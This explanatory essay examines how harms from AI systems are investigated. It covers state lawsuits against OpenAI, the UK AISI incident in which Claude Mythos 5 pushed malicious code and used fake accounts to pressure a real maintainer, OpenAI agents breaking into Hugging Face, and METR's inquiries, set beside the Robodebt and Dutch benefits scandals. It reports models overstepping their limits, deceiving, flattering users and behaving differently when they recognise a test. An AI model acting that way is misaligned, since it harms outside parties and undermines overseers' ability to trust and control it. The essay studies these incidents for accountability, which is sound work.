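In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, and that as a result the chatbot has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, addicted minors and caused users to lose their critical thinking skills. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and breaches of consumer law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

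On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages.

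*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that there are also dozens of private suits. Iowa's petition cites two brought by parents, which Opsahl describes in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide, and the other that it gave a teenager false reassurance about drugs before he died. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

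The private and public suits need different evidence. Parents who sue over a death have to show that ChatGPT probably caused it. A state that sues under consumer law can generally win penalties by showing that the company misled the public, even if it can't prove what happened to any one customer. Florida's complaint cites a study in which roughly 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors. The study may help show that advertisements for ChatGPT exaggerated its reliability, but it doesn't show that an error hurt anyone. Florida would need causal evidence for its negligence claim.

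The claims also require different counterfactuals. If the claim is that OpenAI concealed risks, the question is what people would have done if the company had disclosed them. Some might have kept their children off ChatGPT, while others might have clicked past the warning. If the claim is that the design was dangerous, the right comparison is with a safer ChatGPT, and a world without chatbots is the wrong comparison for either claim.

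In response, OpenAI told reporters that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before that change, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections don't work as intended. Investigators can still use the new version as a specific point of comparison, by asking whether a given harm would have happened with its safeguards in place.

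The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that someone would have come to harm anyway, but they don't rule out that a chatbot contributed, since it may make the most difference to people already at risk. A count of good replies is also incomplete evidence unless the bad ones are considered too.

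Legal causation is also hard to prove, because courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a shooting as a free act that breaks the causal chain from someone else's earlier negligence. Courts make exceptions, particularly when the defendant could have foreseen the act, which may be why the states stress that the harms were foreseeable.

The states also complain about OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' computers. Causation is much simpler there, because no person's decision comes between the agent's actions and the damage. Idaho also alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which is a forecast that evidence about past harms can't confirm.

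### What chat logs and base rates can show

Chat logs are the best evidence in the private suits. They can show who raised a subject first, whether the person already had a plan, whether ChatGPT discouraged them from talking to relatives, and how its replies changed over months. If someone described a plan in detail before mentioning it to the chatbot, it is harder to argue that the chatbot gave them the idea, though the chatbot may still have weakened their doubts.

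One transcript may not contain everything that produced a reply. Florida's complaint describes a memory feature, introduced in 2024 and on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. An investigator would therefore need the details stored from those conversations as well as the transcript, and would need to know which version of the model was running. The logs also don't show what the person read elsewhere, what friends told them, or what they would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently.

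Lawyers find these chat logs by starting from a tragedy and looking back, which makes a disturbing conversation seem like stronger evidence than it is. To judge how strong the evidence is, we would need to know how often similar conversations end without harm. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress suggest that conversations about suicide are common, but the estimates don't cover what happened to those users afterwards.

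The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This figure is rough because ChatGPT users are not a representative sample of the world's population, but the number would be large in any case. Dozens of lawsuits are therefore compatible with ChatGPT having caused very few deaths, having caused hundreds, or having prevented more than it caused.

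If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but the excess fraction would be only 1 − 1/1.01, or about 1%. No family could win a lawsuit on the rates alone, so each would have to rely on evidence from the logs in its own case.

Nobody knows what effect chatbots have on rates of psychosis. Rates among heavy users, or among people with a history of psychosis, would be far more useful than a world average, but medical records don't show who uses chatbots. Mass shootings are rarer than psychosis, so comparing rates is unlikely to show whether chatbots contribute to them.

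### Running the same model again

To test what caused an AI model's behaviour, researchers can rerun the model from a particular moment, which they cannot do with a person. They give it the same information it had then, change one condition and let it continue. A model's output is partly random, so they repeat each condition many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, investigated one of its own tests after it went wrong in July 2026. AISI had asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to do so by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the developer in charge to accept it. The code was never accepted, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment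 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The incident happened only because several things went wrong at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. Without internet access, the model could not have reached the maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

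The choice of model mattered too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in ten of 122 runs across seven models, a model took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and one was among the other models' 79 runs (about 1%). If the models faced similar tasks, most of these incidents would not have happened with a different model, and none would have happened without internet access. Both the developer's model and the tester's settings therefore pass the but-for test.

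During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then ran Mythos 5 from the edited summary, using another AI model to simulate the internet so that nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

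Correcting the mistake did not stop the attack, which suggests that the mistake did not cause it. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Most of the other models tested also often continued the attack, although in separate runs of the same situation they answered that it would harm a real person.

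Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its errors about the maintainer all favoured continuing the task. For example, it often treated a file written for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish tasks. The replays can't test this because they change only what the model reads, not its training.

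### How far to trust a replay

With only 25 runs per condition, chance can noticeably affect the measured rates. Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. Even 25 out of 25 is compatible with a model that stops about one time in eight. The gap between the two conditions is large enough that the main finding holds despite this uncertainty, but 25 runs would easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

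The replays also differ from the original event in ways that could matter. The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones in every condition. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they are better evidence about why Mythos 5 didn't stop than about why it started. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

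To study how attacks begin, AISI wrote 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their written reasoning showed it was mainly because an attack looked impractical, so they might attack more often where it was easier.

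The hardest problem is that a model may notice it is being tested, which can make it look worse or better than it would be in real use. A model that identifies its surroundings as simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave well for that reason.

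AISI and Anthropic therefore interpret the newer models' results differently. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to such improvements, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Looking only at runs where a model's reasoning doesn't mention being tested may not settle this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was under test in just 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the test was for, it said its conduct 45% of the time, so AISI's caution seems right for now.

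Anthropic and AISI both judged that Mythos 5 behaved worst, and Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups, because they discussed their findings as they worked. Both also have an interest in how blame is divided, since Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test that allowed this conduct. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, whose review will be a useful check.

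Replays could also help in the chatbot lawsuits, if the developer has kept a snapshot of the model. Suppose investigators rerun the point in a conversation where a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. The chatbot endorses it again in 40 of 100 runs with the memory feature on, and in 10 of 100 with it off. The excess fraction is 1 − 10/40, so apart from random error, there is at least a 75% chance that the memory feature caused the original reply. Confounding is not a concern, because the investigators changed only the memory feature.

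The harm also depends on how the user responded to the reply. If there is a 60% chance that the reply made the difference to what the person did next, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance that the memory feature caused the harm is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. That is less than half, even though each step is more likely than not. The 60% is also much harder to estimate than the 75%. Once the chatbot gives a different reply, researchers can't use the rest of the transcript, because the person would have written something different back. They could simulate the user with another model, but they would then be measuring that model's responses instead of the person's.

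## Investigations and public inquiries

Investigators need records to replay a model or read a chat log, and the organisation under suspicion usually holds them. How much an inquiry can find out therefore depends heavily on who set it up and what it can demand. The best-documented inquiries into automated systems concern government benefits, in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and the Dutch tax authority used older risk-scoring software, not frontier models. In 2026 METR began two inquiries into AI agents, the first with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

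| Inquiry | Who began it | How long the harm had lasted | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt Royal Commission, 2022–23 | A newly elected government | About four years | Could compel documents and testimony |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiry, 2020 | Parliament | More than a decade | Could question witnesses under oath |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, by agreement | Days | Whatever OpenAI agreed to |
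| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, by agreement | Hours in each incident | Whatever Anthropic agreed to |

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures, so the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The method could produce a false debt for almost anyone with irregular work, and these people are especially likely to need benefits.

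The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each on average (The New Daily, 2023). It had demanded around A$1.76 billion (The New Daily, 2025).

The scheme began with a limited release, but by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. During the limited release, officials could have checked a random sample of a few hundred debts against payslips to find out how many were wrong before sending the rest of the notices.

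Officials were also warned several times that Robodebt's use of income averaging was unlawful. In 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few other recipients knew about the rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded that the method was unlawful, but its advice stayed in draft. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* describes the Royal Commission's later recommendation that officials finalise such advice within three months or explain why they had not.

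A weak review can be worse than none if an agency can cite it in its own defence. After journalists and an online campaign began publicising recipients' stories in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the Robodebt scheme. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, but ministers cited it to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later criticised the offices of both the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

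The scheme stopped only after legal aid lawyers took recipients' cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it settled a subsequent class action. The New Daily put the settlement at $1.2 billion and RealKM put it at $1.8 billion. The figures differ mostly because people count the cancelled debts differently. Only $112 million of the settlement was compensation on top of refunds and cancellations.

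### What the Royal Commission added

The main legal question had already been answered when the Robodebt Royal Commission started work in August 2022. The commission's contribution was to establish who had known what, and when, which required documents that no recipient or journalist could get. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). It also heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours.

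The scheme belonged to the previous government, so the new one had little to lose from a thorough inquiry. An inquiry under a new government avoids the self-interest that discourages agencies from reviewing their own rules, but it has to wait for an election. In this case, it came almost three years after the previous government had conceded in court.

The Royal Commission's final report, in July 2023, made 57 recommendations (Coade, 2023, *Government's 'anti-welfare' robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice*). One was for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A sealed chapter recommended that the police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and others investigate individuals. The government has since released the chapter, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all those investigations are complete. The anti-corruption commission produced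 a report of more than 400 pages on six people (NACC, 2026) but held no public hearings. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further $475 million to settle a second class action, which relied on evidence from the Royal Commission.

The Royal Commission could attribute the false debts to the scheme without a comparison group, because the law determined what people owed. Without income averaging, the government would have had no grounds for demanding the money. Attributing deaths is much harder. In 2019 the government told Parliament that 2,030 people had died after receiving a first letter from the scheme between July 2016 and October 2018. To estimate how many of them would otherwise have lived, researchers would need the death rate among similar benefit recipients who got no letter. The Royal Commission also heard detailed evidence from families about particular suicides, which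 is stronger evidence of the scheme's role in those deaths than the total is of its effect on deaths overall.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether parents qualified. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother received €15,000 in benefit but paid only €900 of her required €1,000 contribution, the authority could demand the whole €15,000 back. It also treated many parents as fraudsters on little evidence and refused them payment plans. As a result, some lost their homes or jobs.

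From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. Being a foreign national raised the score, and the staff could not see why the model had picked a parent. The model decided only whom to check. The repayment rule and the officials who treated whole groups of parents as suspects probably caused more of the harm than the model did. Nobody knows how many of the parents would have avoided harm if the authority had chosen applications at random.

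In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers set her advice aside, and Parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families in the same group and also recommended compensation. Unlike its Australian counterpart, the Dutch ombudsman reached the right conclusion, but it could not force the authority to pay.

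The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had failed to protect parents. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, working from documents and parents' accounts, did more than the courts to expose the scandal, together with two persistent members of parliament.

Parliament set up its first inquiry in 2020. The inquiry committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November and published *Unprecedented Injustice* a month later. The report blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and Parliament, which had passed the law. The government resigned in January 2021, although the same prime minister returned to office after the election. Prosecutors had already declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. A second, wider inquiry into the government's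 treatment of suspected fraud reported in 2024 and warned that the same thing could happen again.

The number of known victims kept growing after the first inquiry. Early estimates were about 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for compensation, which starts at €30,000, and the government has accepted more than 35,000 of the applications. Some of the growth came from broader criteria and some from people who had never complained, so an evaluator who counted complaints in 2018 would have missed most of the harm.

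In the Dutch case, the authorities placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020, and many people blamed the scandal. Statistics Netherlands then compared affected families with similar unaffected families, and in 2022 it reported no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely. Critics, including the statistician Richard Gill, argued that the data and the method could not support that conclusion. If the tax authority singled out families who were already in difficulty, the result depends on how well the study adjusted for those difficulties. Even if the average effect was zero, debt could still have led to a placement in some families.

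### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested. As with the benefit schemes, outsiders noticed the break-in first. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

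OpenAI then agreed to an outside inquiry by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The speed was an advantage because memories were fresh and OpenAI still had most of the records. By comparison, the Royal Commission's report came out almost eight years after Robodebt began.

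OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related misconduct by its agents had begun earlier and continued afterwards. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six of the questions closely followed a list that METR had published. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

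The investigators could not examine several questions that a regulator would want to ask. These included how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not consider whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

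OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. For example, the investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

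METR took no payment from OpenAI, following its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to run OpenAI's models. A cash fee of that size would look like a much bigger conflict of interest. METR spent the credits on analysing the evidence and could not have used them to pay salaries. But it could not have done the inquiry in the same way without them, so OpenAI controlled how much analysis was possible.

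### Six days instead of two

The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. The extra visits gave them much more data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, it supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set.

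Records selected for signs of an attack can show how the attackers reasoned, but not what share of agents attacked. If 300 of 1,000 agents attack and investigators receive only the records of those 300, it will look as if every agent attacked. A broader set of records covered agents that could have joined the attack, whether or not they did.

They also tested how complete their evidence was by trying to trace a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages to records they held. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many records had small gaps. Few inquiries into AI incidents have published a check like this, which takes little work.

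The records were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one record and about 65 working years for all 1,300. The investigators had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked extracts by hand where they could.

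GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. It also missed a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would help, if OpenAI allowed the records to go to a competitor's system.

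The other 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not run replays like the UK AI Security Institute's on this model. They could read the reasons it gave for attacking, but could not change one fact and see whether it still attacked.

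### Was the inquiry independent?

The investigators wrote that their work relies on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, contains a similar admission. METR had kept a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim because it is hard to defend is good practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have left out an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

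Critics of the OpenAI inquiry argue that no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence, edited out what it considered confidential and could have ended the arrangement at any time. It also got favourable publicity for allowing an outside investigation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the related argument that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close socially to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might well have to withdraw from an audit.

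METR responds that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable and that the inquiry sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted records, let the investigators question nine of its researchers in some depth, and responded to criticism of its data by providing more. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, so the August report does not seem to have ended the relationship.

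The critics are right about the terms, but the findings still have some value. The report embarrassed OpenAI, and its positive findings rest on the agents' recorded words and actions, which redaction can't easily fabricate. Its negative findings are less secure. The statement that investigators saw no successful tampering of a certain kind is reliable only if they had the right records and an AI model read them properly. The report gives the public no independent evidence on the excluded questions, such as whether OpenAI's fixes will work.

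Voluntary inquiries will miss the cases where the evidence is worst. A company that expects a bad report can refuse an inquiry, or give investigators two days and no extension. If five companies have serious incidents and only the two with the best explanations allow an inquiry, the published reports will make the industry look more careful than it is.

### Congress and the courts

Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the incident. Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026), and senators from both parties asked the company for information.

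Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), whereas a former prime minister had to answer the Robodebt Royal Commission's questions in public. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, which would give them something like the Royal Commission's powers, but Altman had only been invited. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

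The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents, which METR could not do. But a suit about unauthorised access gives a court little reason to ask how the behaviour arose in training. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government should evaluate the systemic failures behind such incidents, with a view to regulation.

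### Looking for root causes

METR published a proposal for much deeper investigations the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. Investigators would establish what happened, look for the cause in how the company had trained and used the model, and check whether the planned fixes addressed that cause. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

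The table compares the access that METR considers necessary, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators got at OpenAI.

| What METR asks for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Not the main one |
| Complete records, or the test environments | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; training was out of scope |
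| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. This applies the but-for test to training. If a model cheats in 30% of test runs, and a version trained without one set of exercises cheats in 5%, those exercises account for most of the cheating. Ablation is expensive because the company would have to retrain at least part of the model for every suspected cause. The but-for test fails here too if several sets of exercises were each enough to produce the behaviour.

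Even investigators with full access may not find the cause of a problem. After a series of incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic studied its own training data and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning that worried it most. Its other findings are still useful for prevention. The problem had become less common in newer models, and adding more alignment training reduced it on one test.

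### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's second inquiry examines four incidents between January and July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

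These terms are considerably better than OpenAI's, especially on time and the dates covered. The inquiry was also useful before it reported anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth in a set of records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

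Anthropic's first public account was also too favourable to its model. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the internet was real, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but a reader who had only the first account would have blamed a misconfigured network and looked for the remedy there.

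METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. Its *Updates* listed no report on them on 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what the company may redact from the final report.

METR's other recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on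 much more inside information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

Better access can therefore produce a report that outsiders are less able to check. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and review by other researchers would help most with evidence of that kind. Cotra, who had worked on the OpenAI inquiry a month earlier, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. A financial auditor can certify accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to check them. There is no agreed way yet to check whether an AI system would try to escape human control,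 so an evaluator's assurance can't replace the evidence in the same way.

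## What a credible evaluation of a frontier model requires

METR's investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had deactivated it. An evaluation that starts after the event depends on what the developer happened to keep, and it cannot include new measurements from before the release. A credible evaluation therefore has to start before the model is released. The steps are listed below in order, each with the failure it prevents.

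| When | Step | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write down predictions | People remember expecting whatever happened |
| | Choose the outcomes | The developer reports the measures that improved |
| | Measure the baseline | Old differences look like effects of the model |
| At release | Record who gets which version, and when | Users of the old and new models get mixed up |
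| | Delay the release for a random group | There is no comparison group |
| During use | Keep model snapshots and logs | Nobody can reconstruct what the model did |
| | Link accounts to outside data | The evidence stops when the user closes the window |
| Afterwards | Follow an analysis plan fixed in advance | Chance patterns pass for findings |
| | Publish whatever the result | Only flattering studies appear |

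### Predictions with a number and a date

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Because the forecast named a test, a number and a date, it was clearly wrong. Todd also published some looser expectations in March 2025, and could say only that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow.

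For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25. One event is a poor test of a forecaster, but an average over dozens of questions is a good one.

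Recorded forecasts also let readers check sweeping claims about forecasters, such as Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI, as Todd says, but not on every test or in every year.

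Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do, which seems easier to predict than what it will change. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021, and found that the technical ones held up while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. But total employment depends on many things besides AI, so this is weak evidence that they understood AI's effects.

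A developer should therefore predict the new model's effect, meaning the difference in outcomes between people who get it and people who don't. Such forecasts are usually impossible to score, because the model is either released or not, and only one of the two outcomes can be observed. If a randomly chosen group gets the model late, both can be observed at once. For example, a developer might predict that people with the new model will use it 5% more each day than people with the old one, and that both groups will have equally many psychiatric emergencies. Eight weeks later, anyone with the data can check both predictions.

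Evaluators can now also get independent predictions cheaply from AI forecasters. In a summer 2026 forecasting tournament, ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well AI predicts how one event would affect another, and evaluators need predictions of this kind. One way to find out would be to score such predictions against the outcomes of a series of releases.

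### Outcomes and baselines

Organisations that choose their own measures of success tend to do well on them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a US border agency's system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo. The agency reported beating its target on every measure, including how often the system was running and how many people it stopped from boarding, but none of the measures covered false alarms. An AI company could similarly choose to measure minutes of use and user satisfaction, both of which a chatbot might improve by flattering people.

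It helps to measure each benefit together with the harm it could bring. The US Social Security Administration aimed to decide new disability claims in 215 days on average, and promoted automation to help meet that target. Ho and colleagues point out that the agency's plan hardly addressed the automated tools' accuracy. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring later outcomes too. For a diagnostic tool, that could mean tracking how many patients return to hospital as well as how often the tool is right.

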